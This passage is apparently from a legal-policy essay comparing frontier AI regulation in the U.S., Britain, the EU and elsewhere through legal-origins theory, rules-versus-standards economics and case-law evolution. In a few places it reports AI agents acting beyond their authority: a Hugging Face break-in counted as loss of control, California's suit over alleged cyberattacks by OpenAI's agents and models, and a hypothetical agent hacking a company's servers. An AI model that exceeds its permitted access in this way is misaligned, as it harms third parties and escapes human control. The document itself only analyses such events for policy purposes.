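Congress has not enacted a general safety law for frontier models. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that Illinois had just passed its own frontier safety bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have displaced state laws on AI model development for three years but left states free to regulate how people deploy and use models. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

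On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. House, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, with five cosponsors, including Trahan. It uses much of California's wording but addresses several of the objections to self-written plans.

- The Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for plans within 180 days and review them every year.
- Large developers would hire an outside auditor annually to check that they had followed their plans.
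- The very largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to decide whether the plan and safeguards were good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months.
- Developers would report incidents within 72 hours. Any loss of control would count, even if nobody was hurt, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would almost certainly qualify.
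- Each day of a continuing violation could cost up to $1 million. A breach lasting 90 days could therefore cost $90 million.
- The secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The verifiers would judge whether safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Hand formula instead compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster would meet the bill's definition, because its expected loss is only $10 billion. If a $100 million safeguard would halve the chance of disaster, it would avoid $5 billion in expected losses. Leaving it out would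 be negligent under the Hand formula, but the model would meet the bill's definition without it. The Department of Commerce might be able to correct this through its minimum requirements.

The verifiers' incentives are another weakness. Developers would choose and presumably pay them, much as companies pay their financial auditors. The bill addresses this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a licence. But it would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes the pressure to be careful that common law normally puts on professionals.

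Senate negotiators have been discussing a duty closer to the one that California and New York abandoned. Companies would have to design the most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The government could block a release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the secretary of commerce might also be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps.

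This would use the language of negligence in an unfamiliar way, because an official would decide before release what a careful company should do, rather than a jury deciding after an accident. A judge would review the official's decision. The government could therefore act against a careless developer that had not yet caused an accident.

Some Democrats would rather make private lawsuits easier. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House member's draft to help people sue developers for damages. The draft came out on the same day that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a framework for catastrophic risks. Cantwell wants scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models.

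None of these proposals was close to becoming law in September. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described the Senate bill as the most likely route to action in 2026 but reported disputes over how far it should go. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House over the summer but none had reached the floor. One of the eleven matches the description of the FRONTIER Act. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed both chambers by then will lapse.

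### Preemption and the states

The argument over federal law is partly about who gets to experiment. Supporters of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, want to spare developers a patchwork of state rules. Obernolte's summary of the FRONTIER Act makes that case, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The state rules don't differ much at the moment, since New York copied most of its statute from California. But a state could bring back a duty of care only if federal law left it free to do so.

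The June draft's line between developing and using a model would be hard to apply. Under SB 53, for example, one plan covers both testing a model inside the company and the decision to release it. The FRONTIER Act partly addressed the critics' objections. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, welcomed its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases.

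Preemption can also remove judge-made law. A federal statute stopped states from imposing different "requirements" on certain medical devices. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the statute also barred a patient's common-law claims, because a jury's verdict can impose a requirement just as a state legislature can. The Senate negotiators want to block states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, such as help with nuclear and biological weapons. Unless they explicitly protect private lawsuits, they could stop courts from developing common-law standards for the largest harms.

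The executive branch has tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Department of Commerce to list the most burdensome of these laws and threatened some states' broadband funding. It singled out Colorado's AI Act for criticism. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

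An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force needs a court to agree. It could argue that states are unlawfully regulating interstate commerce. That argument looks weak after *National Pork Producers Council v Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of the pork came from other states.

A free speech argument may be stronger. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech. The court thought the law probably compelled the company to speak on controversial subjects. SB 53 also compels companies to publish documents, but a test of whether an AI model would help someone make nerve agents is much less political than a definition of hate speech. A court could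 reasonably uphold SB 53 and still strike down the social media law.

### Britain's principles and its missing bill

Britain has relied on broad principles without giving them the force of law. A government white paper of March 2023 set out five: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and the ability to contest decisions and seek redress. Regulators apply them under their existing powers. The medicines regulator deals with diagnostic software, for example, and the data protection regulator with personal information in training data. In the white paper, the government said it expected to add a statutory duty for regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but it did not introduce one.

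This arrangement works tolerably well for AI in a field that already has a regulator. It is much less effective for general-purpose models, which belong to no particular field. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it depends on developers' agreement and has no general power to demand access or stop a release.

The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Ministers then delayed the legislation several times and had not published a draft by the end of 2025. Parliament could pass such a law quickly because Britain has no written constitution or federal system. Ministers chose to wait, partly because they wanted American investment and were reluctant to act before Washington did.

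Lawyers have tried to reduce the uncertainty in the meantime. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and practitioners led by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, published a draft legal statement on liability for AI harms. It starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality, so responsibility must fall on people or companies. It explains how existing private law, above all negligence, would apply to those who build and use AI. The Hangzhou Internet Court also started from AI's lack of legal personality when it refused to enforce a chatbot's promise.

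The statement will not bind any court, but courts have adopted the Taskforce's reasoning before. In November 2019 it published a statement concluding that English law can treat cryptoassets as property. A month later a High Court judge adopted that reasoning in a case about a bitcoin ransom, and other judges followed. Parliament confirmed the position in a 2025 statute with only one operative section.

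The Taskforce works out general answers before disputes reach a judge. This is closer to what law professors do in civil-law countries, where courts often rely on scholarly commentaries on the code. The Taskforce is a cheap way to find out what the law probably is, but it cannot create an incident-reporting duty or give an inspector the right to examine a model, so it does not replace the missing bill.

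### Detailed statutes and open duties

English and American statutes are often longer and more specific than the continental codes. The French civil code deals with harm by animals in one sentence, which makes the owner or user liable even if the animal has escaped. England's Animals Act 1971 distinguishes dangerous species from others and sets three conditions for liability for the others. In 2003 the House of Lords divided three to two over what those conditions meant in a case about frightened horses that had run onto a road.

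The usual explanation is that common-law judges saw statutes as exceptions to the law they had made themselves and interpreted them narrowly, so drafters tried to list every case they wanted to cover. Those who wrote civil codes, by contrast, expected judges to reason from the code's principles. There are many exceptions, including the American antitrust statute of 1890, which bans contracts "in restraint of trade" and leaves the courts to decide which contracts that covers.

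The American AI laws fit the pattern only in part. SB 53's main chapter defines 12 terms, the RAISE Act 16 and the FRONTIER Act 22, and the definition of catastrophic risk has the expected exceptions and sub-exceptions. But most of this detail determines who must act and when. The central question is which precautions a developer must take, and there SB 53 requires only a description of the company's approach.

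The EU AI Act fits the pattern even less well. Most EU members are civil-law countries, yet the Act's duties for high-risk systems are much more specific than anything in SB 53.

The FRONTIER Act would explicitly give the Department of Commerce the power to decide what a safety plan must contain. Congress has had more reason to grant such powers in plain words since *Loper Bright* (2024), when the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

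Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 combines the two styles most completely. It has 241 sections and 17 schedules, yet many of its main duties require only "proportionate" measures. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has had to write long codes of practice to explain what those measures are.

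## The case that legal tradition explains little

The AI laws of California, Britain and the EU are a poor fit for the usual account of common-law and civil-law drafting, but three examples are too few to settle much. Economists have compared the two traditions across far more countries, and some think the difference is large. Anyone arguing that tradition explains little about AI rules has to address that evidence first.

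### The legal origins thesis

In the late 1990s a group of economists began scoring countries' laws and comparing the scores by legal family. *The Economic Consequences of Legal Origins* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 2008) brings together a decade of this work and offers a historical explanation for the findings. English landowners and merchants wanted courts that would protect property and contracts from the Crown. The French revolutionaries, and then Napoleon, wanted to use state power to change property rights without interference from judges. Each country built its preference into its legal institutions and the training of its lawyers, and the preference outlasted the original politics. On this view, common law therefore tends to support private markets, while civil law tends to replace market outcomes with ones the state prefers.

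Most other countries got their legal tradition through conquest or colonisation. This helps the statistical analysis, because these countries did not choose their tradition to suit their economies. The studies cover up to 150 countries, of which 42 have English legal origins, 84 French, 19 German and five Scandinavian.

One study counted the steps needed to open a business legally in 85 countries. The result, with rounded figures, is:

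ln(steps) = 3.44 + 0.69 × French + 0.52 × German − 0.19 × Scandinavian − 0.20 × ln(income per head)

In the formula, each family's name stands for 1 if the country belongs to that family and 0 if it doesn't. At an income of $10,000 a head, the formula gives about five steps in a common-law country, ten in a French-origin country and between eight and nine in a German-origin one. Scandinavian countries do not differ reliably from common-law ones in the number of steps, but they have the heaviest labour regulation of any family, so "civil law" covers some quite different approaches to regulation. The gap in labour regulation between French-origin and common-law countries is about two-fifths of the distance between the least and most regulated countries in the sample.

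Applied to AI, the thesis predicts more regulation in civil-law countries and a distinct style of legislation in common-law ones. La Porta and colleagues say that common-law statutes are often imprecise because legislators expect courts to work out the details. California's frontier AI law fits that description reasonably well. Yet lawyers usually describe English statutes as longer and more specific than the continental codes. These two respectable accounts of the common-law tradition predict opposite drafting styles, so there is reason to be cautious about using the tradition to explain any particular AI statute.

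### Errors, empires and wars

Some of the early evidence was wrong. The first studies relied on an index that scored 49 countries on six shareholder rights, with one point for each. In *'Law and Finance' Revisited* (2008), Spamann checked the law in 46 of these countries against the original statutes and cases, with help from local lawyers, and had to correct the scores of 33. The United States fell from 5, the highest score in the sample, to 2, the lowest. Austria and Germany had almost identical provisions on new share issues, but the original index gave Austria a point and Germany none. After the corrections, common-law countries no longer had systematically stronger shareholder rights, and countries in the German legal family had the highest average.

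La Porta and three colleagues revised the index, and common-law countries still scored better. Spamann objects that they changed what some of the components measured, in ways that are hard to justify or replicate. Common-law countries also score better on other newer measures of investor protection. Spamann's corrections were to the index of shareholder rights, so they don't affect the finding about opening a business.

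A more general problem is that armies and colonial administrators brought much more than legal systems. A British colony might also get the English language, British trade links and a British-style civil service, any of which could affect how it regulates business today. In 2011 Daniel Klerman and three co-authors tried to separate the effect of law from these other influences by using places whose legal tradition differs from their colonizer's, such as Mauritius, which Britain ruled for over 150 years without replacing its French-derived private law. They found that colonial policy other than law explained economic growth better than legal tradition did, but their results for other outcomes were mixed. The link between colonial experience and the content of present-day laws "remains unclear", according to *Colonial Experiences and Contemporary Laws*, by Chang, Chilton and colleagues.

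Rich countries also pose a difficulty for the legal-origin explanation. Roe (2006), in *Legal Origins, Politics, and Modern Stock Markets*, points out that foreign armies invaded and occupied nearly every core civil-law nation in the twentieth century, while no core common-law nation suffered a comparable collapse. After 1945 the damaged countries had to rebuild and contain communism, and many of their governments cared little about stock markets. In a sample of 27 countries, wartime destruction predicted the later strength of financial markets about as well as legal origin did.

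The two explanations apply to nearly the same countries, so regressions can't do much to distinguish them, and Roe admits that there are too few countries for sophisticated statistics. The argument depends more on whether each mechanism is believable. Roe has a good point about the United States, which protects investors through a dense code of securities regulation and a large public agency. Measured by budget and staff, the country regulates financial markets more intensively than civil-law countries do, which is odd if common law means light regulation.

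La Porta and colleagues reply to such critics that legal origin is almost certainly not just a stand-in for culture, politics or history. They also object that critics attack one finding at a time and ignore the breadth of the pattern. That objection is fair, but some of the findings support Roe. For instance, civil-law countries rely more on military conscription, and a country that a neighbour has recently occupied has an obvious reason to keep a large army.

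Legal tradition may explain little about AI rules mainly because the field is so new. *Do Legal Origins Predict Legal Substance?* (Bradford, Chang and colleagues, 2021) coded property and antitrust law in detail across countries. Shared legal origins strongly predicted whether two countries had similar property law, but did little to predict similarity in antitrust law. The paper suggests that origin matters in well-established fields and much less in recent ones. AI safety law is far newer than antitrust. Negligence law is much older, so if tradition does shape how countries deal with AI, its influence is more likely to appear in compensation for accidents than in a rule about training compute.

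### Is Europe more cautious about risk?

Studies that compare European and American risk regulation are more relevant to AI safety than studies of stock markets. They usually examine whether Europe or the United States is more precautionary, meaning that it acts earlier and more strictly while a danger is still uncertain.

In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) compared how strictly the two regulated 100 risks in each year from 1970 to 2004. They drew the risks at random from 2,878 distinct risks collected from hundreds of published lists, to avoid the bias of relying on the few famous cases most people think of, such as genetically modified food. On average, they found no significant difference over the period, though there was some evidence that Europe became modestly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990.

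The method has its own bias, because the lists were in English, came mostly from academic work, and had more than four times as many entries about the United States as about Europe. It is still considerably better than choosing cases from memory.

A 2011 book, *The Reality of Precaution*, added detailed case studies. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) summarises the results. Europe became more precautionary about genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change. The United States became more precautionary about mad cow disease, fine-particle air pollution, smoking and terrorism. In the random sample, the two were equally strict throughout for about a third of the risks. For another fifth, one side was stricter throughout, and those cases were split almost evenly between Europe and the United States.

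Vogel (2012) argues instead, in *The Politics of Precaution*, that American health, safety and environmental regulation was stricter than Europe's between 1960 and 1990, and that Europe's then became stricter. Wiener and colleagues reply that only 5% of the risks in their sample show such a reversal, and that Vogel's cases are the prominent ones. Their argument seems stronger, but legal tradition is a poor explanation in either case. If there is no general difference in caution, tradition has nothing to explain. If there was a reversal around 1990, tradition can't have been the reason, because it hardly changed in those years.

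*Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe* (Wiener and Rogers, 2002) considered legal systems as one of five explanations for the mixed pattern, along with politics, risk perceptions, trade protection and the merits of each case. None fully explained it.

These studies all measure how strict the rules are, but the dispute over AI is also about their form. The political scientist Robert Kagan's *Adversarial Legalism* (2001) is more helpful on form. Kagan draws on case studies and cross-national comparisons, on subjects from criminal justice and accident compensation to a long fight over dredging Oakland's harbour. He concludes that Americans settle policy questions through lawyers and courts far more than people in other rich democracies do. His main explanation is that Americans want government to do a lot to protect them but distrust concentrated power, so they divide authority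 among many bodies and let private parties enforce the law.

Kagan contrasts the United States with other countries, including Britain, which shares the common law of negligence. But English judges usually decide accident cases without a jury, and legislation there fixes bereavement damages at a modest sum. These differences give American families more reason to sue but have little to do with precedent. So the many lawsuits against OpenAI are better evidence of an American way of governing than of a common-law one.

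### AI laws by legal tradition

Park divides jurisdictions into those that have passed or are preparing a horizontal AI law and those that regulate by sector or use. The table adds each jurisdiction's legal tradition and shows the position in March 2026 unless marked with a later date.

| Jurisdiction | Main tradition | Horizontal AI law | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Civil law in most members | Passed | Adopted in 2024, amended in July 2026 |
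| South Korea | Civil law | Passed | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| Vietnam | Civil law, with socialist influence | Passed | In force since 1 March 2026 |
| Peru | Civil law | Passed | Statute of 2023; detailed regulations in force since January 2026 |
| Colorado | Common law | Passed | Adopted in 2024; legislators postponed the start to 30 June 2026 |
| Brazil | Civil law | Bill | Through the Senate, before the lower house |
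| Chile | Civil law | Bill | Through the lower house, before the Senate |
| Colombia | Civil law | Bill | Introduced in July 2025 |
| Mexico | Civil law | Bills | Several competing proposals |
| Japan | Civil law | No | A 2025 act promotes AI and relies on guidance |
| Switzerland | Civil law | No | Government prefers changes sector by sector |
| China | Civil law | No | Separate measures; officials still promising a general law in November 2026 |
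| United States (federal) | Common law | No | Existing agencies and voluntary guidance |
| Britain | Common law, with Scotland mixed | No | Principles without legal force |
| India | Common law | No | 2025 guidelines say a separate law is not needed yet |
| Singapore | Common law | No | Rules adapted to each sector or use |
| Israel | Mixed | No | Policy favours sectoral regulation |
| Canada | Mixed | No | Bill lapsed in January 2025 |

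At first sight tradition does well. Leave out Colorado, which is part of the United States, and the two mixed countries. Of the remaining 15 jurisdictions, eight have a horizontal law or a bill, and all eight are in the civil-law group. None of the four common-law countries has either. If chance alone decided which seven of the 15 had nothing, the probability that all four common-law countries would be among the seven is:

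7/15 × 6/14 × 5/13 × 4/12 ≈ 0.026

The 2.6% result depends on counting bills that have not become law, and many bills fail, as Canada's did. If only enacted laws are counted, the probability rises to 24%, which is no evidence that legal tradition matters.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that each jurisdiction decided independently. South Korea modelled its law on the EU's and drew heavily on Canada's bill, from which it took the term "high-impact AI". The five Latin American countries share languages, trade and much legal scholarship. Treating them as a single case raises the first figure to about 11%. Grouping them this way is crude, but no cruder than treating them as five unrelated cases. Counting the EU's 27 members separately would greatly inflate the correlation, because it would count one EU decision 27 times.

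The line between horizontal and sector-specific AI rules is also uncertain. Japan's 2025 act covers AI in general but relies on guidance and cooperation instead of penalties. If the act counts as horizontal, Japan is no longer an exception to the pattern of civil law countries adopting horizontal rules. Switzerland planned to draft an AI bill by the end of 2026 to carry out a Council of Europe treaty, but its government wanted most changes to stay within particular sectors.

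The table therefore weakly supports a link between civil law and horizontal AI laws, but it can't show what causes the link. Tradition might matter indirectly, if officials trained in civil law find an EU regulation easier to copy than a series of American court decisions. Tradition would then influence whose laws a country copies, which is a smaller claim than the economists make.

### What else could explain the pattern

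The EU's treaties explain a good deal about the AI Act, since EU legislators needed a single-market justification to pass it. In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) argue that Europe's fragmented states have always needed rules to keep the peace and hold their economies together, and that talk of fundamental rights mostly disguises efforts to manage risk and preserve stability. They compare Europe with the United States on privacy, cybersecurity, health care, employment and misinformation. Their explanation is plausible for the EU, but their account of America, which rests on its free markets and distrust of central government, is about as hard to test as legal tradition. As Park points out, the single market also cannot explain South Korea's rules, because South Korea had no such market to protect.

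The effect of federalism is easier to test because nearly every American state has the same legal tradition. Colorado passed a horizontal AI law, California and New York passed laws on frontier models, and many other states did neither, so something other than legal tradition must explain these differences. A federal constitution lets a state act when Congress won't. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate dropped the provision, which left states free to act.

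The location of developers probably matters too. Park observes that the jurisdictions leading AI development have mostly avoided horizontal laws. This explains China's lack of a horizontal law, which legal tradition does not, and the caution of the American federal government, but it is less convincing for Switzerland. California is an awkward case because it regulated the leading American developers even though most of them have their headquarters there. However, the legislature had to settle for a much weaker law than the one it first passed, so the industry may have more influence over what a law requires than over whether there is one.

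Agencies also tend to produce the kinds of rules they have the power to write, as with China's departmental rules. According to Park, South Korea's science ministry wanted a law quickly and wanted to extend its own authority.

Party politics is most useful for explaining timing. On 6 January 2025 Canada's horizontal bill died when prorogation ended the parliamentary session. Two weeks later President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Britain's Labour government promised binding rules in 2024 and then put them off. The EU proposed delaying its high-risk rules after a report on European competitiveness and public criticism from the American vice-president. No country's legal tradition changed in those two years. These shifts are stronger evidence than the table, because comparing a country with its own recent past holds language, history and legal training roughly constant.

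This evidence doesn't prove that the rival explanations are right. With five explanations for 15 jurisdictions, it would be surprising if none of them fit a given case, and politics is particularly easy to invoke after the event. But the rivals can at least explain why countries with the same legal tradition differ and why governments change their minds, which tradition cannot.

### Similar duties for frontier developers

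The EU and two American states have rather similar rules for frontier developers. If legal tradition determined the form of safety rules, the duties they impose should differ clearly.

| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Who writes the safety plan | The developer | The developer |
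| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | The developer, which must justify itself to the AI Office | The developer |
| Who receives the full plan | The AI Office | The public, apart from redactions |
| Report on each new model | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes, published |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York; 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
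| Outside evaluation | Normally required for signatories | Depends on what the plan promises |
| Enforcement | Commission can order a recall or impose a fine | Attorney general can seek a penalty |

Both sets of rules start with a numerical threshold, then require the developer to write a plan and follow it. The EU is stricter on almost every point compared, and the penalties differ widely. But these are differences of degree within the same design. They are also smaller than the difference between the AI Act's short chapter on general-purpose models and its detailed regime for high-risk systems, though the same legislators passed both.

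The EU's Code and California's law resemble each other because both turned an existing industry practice into something closer to a legal duty. Their drafters were regulating the same handful of companies, several of which already had written safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the Code appeared or California passed its law, 16 developers promised to publish such frameworks. The convergence therefore shows that neither tradition prevented lawmakers from adopting an idea that came from industry rather than from a code or a court, but not that lawmakers in any tradition would invent this system for themselves.

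Legal origins may partly explain one remaining difference. American developers must tell the public what they are doing, while European law relies more on telling a regulator. La Porta and colleagues found a similar contrast in securities law across 49 countries. All three civil-law families scored lower than common-law countries on required disclosure to investors, by roughly a quarter to a third of the full scale. Roe would answer that American disclosure rules came from Congress and a federal agency, and that any legislature could copy them. The contrast in AI rules is also only partial, since the EU's Code calls for some publication and both states require some confidential reports.

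## Which approach keeps up with frontier models

Lawmakers in both traditions have adopted similar duties for frontier developers, but at very different speeds. Defenders of case law often say that judges adapt to new technology better than legislators do, and China's regulators can point to rules that took effect within months. "Keeping up" could mean getting a first binding norm quickly, changing it quickly, or writing one that fits the technology for a long time. A slow process matters much less if the resulting norm stays suitable as the technology changes.

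### When a rule is worth writing

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. A rule takes more work to write because somebody has to study the problem first. A standard takes less, but everyone who wants to obey it and every judge who applies it must work out what it requires. People also follow rules more accurately, since they can look up what a rule requires before they act.

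Suppose a rule costs R more to write than a standard and saves s each time someone uses it. Over n uses, the rule is the better choice if:

n × s > R

Suppose a detailed testing rule for AI hiring tools costs €5 million more to write than a duty to test "adequately", and saves €50,000 each time a vendor relies on it. The rule pays for itself after 100 uses, which a market with several hundred vendors would soon reach. A frontier model rule with the same costs and savings might apply to ten developers that each train two such models a year, so it would take five years to pay for itself. If changes in the technology forced a rewrite after 18 months, the rule would have saved only €1.5 million of the €5 million.

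Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, uses the example of waste disposal. Many small businesses throw away the same dry-cleaning and car fluids, so the government should list the permitted methods. For a chemical that hardly anyone uses, a list may not be worth writing. Whether a rule is worth writing depends on how often people face the situation, not how often they sue over it, because thousands of companies can follow a rule without any of them going to court.

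Frontier AI involves both common and rare situations. Chatbots deal with distressed users every day, and any developer may have an incident to report, so rules about whom to tell and how soon are worth writing. Very few companies need to know which safeguards are enough for a model that can find security flaws by itself, and the answer changes with each generation of models, so a standard works better there under Kaplow's formula. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models roughly follow this division, which Kaplow's economics explains better than legal tradition does.

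This does not mean that courts should supply the content of the standard. Kaplow describes precedent as turning a standard into a rule, often late. People can wait decades without guidance for the right case to reach the right court, and the case then gives the court a single data point. A government could have commissioned a study at the start. Kaplow also doubts that fields full of rules change slowly, since legislatures frequently revise tax codes. The weakness of relying on early studies is that officials can only commission them for dangers they have thought of.

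### Does case law improve over time?

In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest offered a reason to expect case law to get better even if judges don't try to improve it. Bad rules lead to waste, so people have more to gain by fighting them in court than by settling. Courts therefore get more chances to replace bad rules than good ones.

A small example shows how this could work. Suppose judges decide by tossing a coin. Each year, there is a 20% chance that someone challenges a bad rule and a 5% chance that someone challenges a good one. A bad rule then has a 10% chance each year of being replaced by a good one, and a good rule has a 2.5% chance of being replaced by a bad one. In the long run, courts will have the good rule 80% of the time. But if they start with the bad rule, the chance that they have the good one is only 39% after five years and 59% after ten. By comparison, ChatGPT had been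 available for only four years in November 2026.

The theory also depends on bad rules attracting more litigation, which some scholars doubt, and it works less well when companies settle, as they did in *Garcia*.

*The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) looks instead at how judges distinguish earlier cases. In its example, a dog bites a stranger, and the owner's liability depends on how aggressive the dog is (a) and how crowded the place is (d), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The owner should have used a leash whenever a + d is at least 1. The first judge hears only about the dog's temperament and holds owners liable if a is above 1/2. If every combination of a and d is equally likely, that precedent gives the wrong answer in a quarter of cases. For example, it excuses the owner of a fairly gentle dog running loose in a playground.

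A later judge can accept the precedent and add location. Owners of gentle dogs are now liable if d is above 3/4, and owners of aggressive dogs if d is above 1/4. The error rate falls from a quarter to an eighth. Judges can also use location to help the side they prefer. A judge who strongly favoured dog owners but still disliked avoidable mistakes would leave the error rate at a quarter. A judge who did not mind mistakes would never hold an owner liable, which would raise it to a half. Even so, Gennaioli and Shleifer find that distinguishing improves the law on average, provided it does not take judges too much effort. They name this result after Benjamin Cardozo, an American judge who wrote that the "eccentricities of judges balance one another". Perfect law requires much stricter conditions, including judges with no bias.

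Courts could plausibly develop rules for chatbots this way. One judge rules on a companion app that a child used, and the next adds the user's age or the company's warnings to the analysis. But in the dog example, the right answer stays the same while judges get closer to it. Gennaioli and Shleifer note that the law in their model settles down if transactions do not keep changing, and frontier models keep changing. By the time appeals courts have dealt with flattery and memory in chatbots, they may face cases about agents that involve facts no earlier litigant had mentioned.

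*The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010), a study of real decisions, is less encouraging. It follows the American doctrine that bars negligence claims for purely financial loss. If a builder fits windows badly and rain ruins the furniture, the owner can sue in tort for the furniture, but if the windows cause no other damage, the owner cannot sue in tort for the cost of refitting them. The doctrine would also obstruct a claim by a company whose servers an AI agent had hacked.

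The three researchers read all 461 state appeal decisions they could find that applied this doctrine to construction disputes between 1970 and 2005. Courts made exceptions in 171 of them. Of these, 114 involved exceptions that most states accept, such as fraud, and 57 involved exceptions that courts elsewhere had rejected. If the law were converging, the rejected exceptions should have died out. They became rarer until the mid-1990s but then came back, so a study that ended ten years earlier would have found convergence. Colorado's courts hold that builders owe homeowners a duty in tort, but courts in neighbouring Utah disagree.

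Construction technology barely changed in those 35 years, so the judges were ruling on an unusually stable subject. The researchers were not hostile to case law. Richard Posner, a federal judge, had helped to start the theory that common law tends towards efficiency, and Andrei Shleifer had co-written the dog-bite model. However, they point out that the doctrine falls on a disputed border between contract and tort, and they expect courts to agree faster on less controversial questions.

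Levmore (2019) argues in *Convergence and Then Downstream Divergence in Torts and Other Law* that legal systems share many of the aims of tort law and then diverge in the details. AI cases will probably go the same way. Courts in Hangzhou and San Francisco can agree fairly easily that a developer owes reasonable care but disagree for years about what a warning must say.

### Four timelines

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimate that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The doubling rate is a rough measure of how fast the technology is improving, and the table applies it to four attempts to make law.

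| Law or case | Start | Binding effect | Months | Doublings at one per 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk hiring tools | Commission proposal, April 2021 | 2 December 2027 | 79 | 22 |
| China's measures on human-like AI services | Published draft, 27 December 2025 | 15 July 2026 | 7 | 1.8 |
| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 | 3.3 |
| *Raine v OpenAI* | Complaint, 26 August 2025 | No ruling on liability by 5 December 2026 | 15 so far | Over 4 so far |

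The last column applies the same doubling time to every row so that the rows can be compared, and it doesn't record actual progress in each period. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and at that rate the EU row would contain about 11 doublings. The results also depend on the starting point. California's legislators began with SB 1047 in February 2024, so their project took 23 months if the vetoed bill counts. The EU was quicker with general-purpose models, for which duties applied 32 months after the Council agreed a text covering general-purpose AI in December 2022.

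The EU's 16-month delay to the high-risk rules spans about 4.4 doublings of METR's time horizon, a roughly twentyfold rise. At the older doubling time of seven months, the rise would be only fivefold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would put the twentyfold rise between 16-fold and 31-fold. The horizon estimates changed more. Counting failed human attempts, for instance, raised them by 28% to 47%.

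Software that ranks CVs can mark women down in 2027 for much the same reasons as in 2021, so the hiring rules do not become outdated in proportion to the twentyfold rise. The delay deprives applicants of protection, but it is weak evidence that the technology has made the rules outdated.

China's 200 days are harder for its rivals to match. But even in that time, models' time horizons would grow by a factor of about three and a half, so no lawmaker in the table could write new rules for each generation of models. A law can keep up with frontier AI only if what it requires in practice can change without going back to the legislature.

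Lawsuits therefore deserve more credit than their row in the table suggests. If courts accept that AI developers owe their users reasonable care, the duty covers each new model from the day of release. A judgment also applies to earlier conduct, whereas most statutes apply only from the date they take effect. Kaplow argues that retroactivity makes sense if a product turns out to have been dangerous all along, because companies that expect it will look for dangers early. A developer that only has to follow current rules has less reason to look for them.

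Public authorities can also sue quickly. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks by its agents and models, including the Hugging Face break-in of July. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The complaint came four months after the break-in, which is faster than any statute in the table. But an engineer choosing a safeguard this month cannot learn from a complaint how a judge will rule in a few years.

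Blycha and colleagues object that courts answer questions about AI agents slowly and after the fact. They propose a register that ties each agent to a legally responsible person, and machine-readable legal terms that software would check whenever the agent acts. This might make it faster to apply law that is already clear. But someone would still have to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard before a programmer could write it into the terms.

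### Why a time horizon does not measure danger

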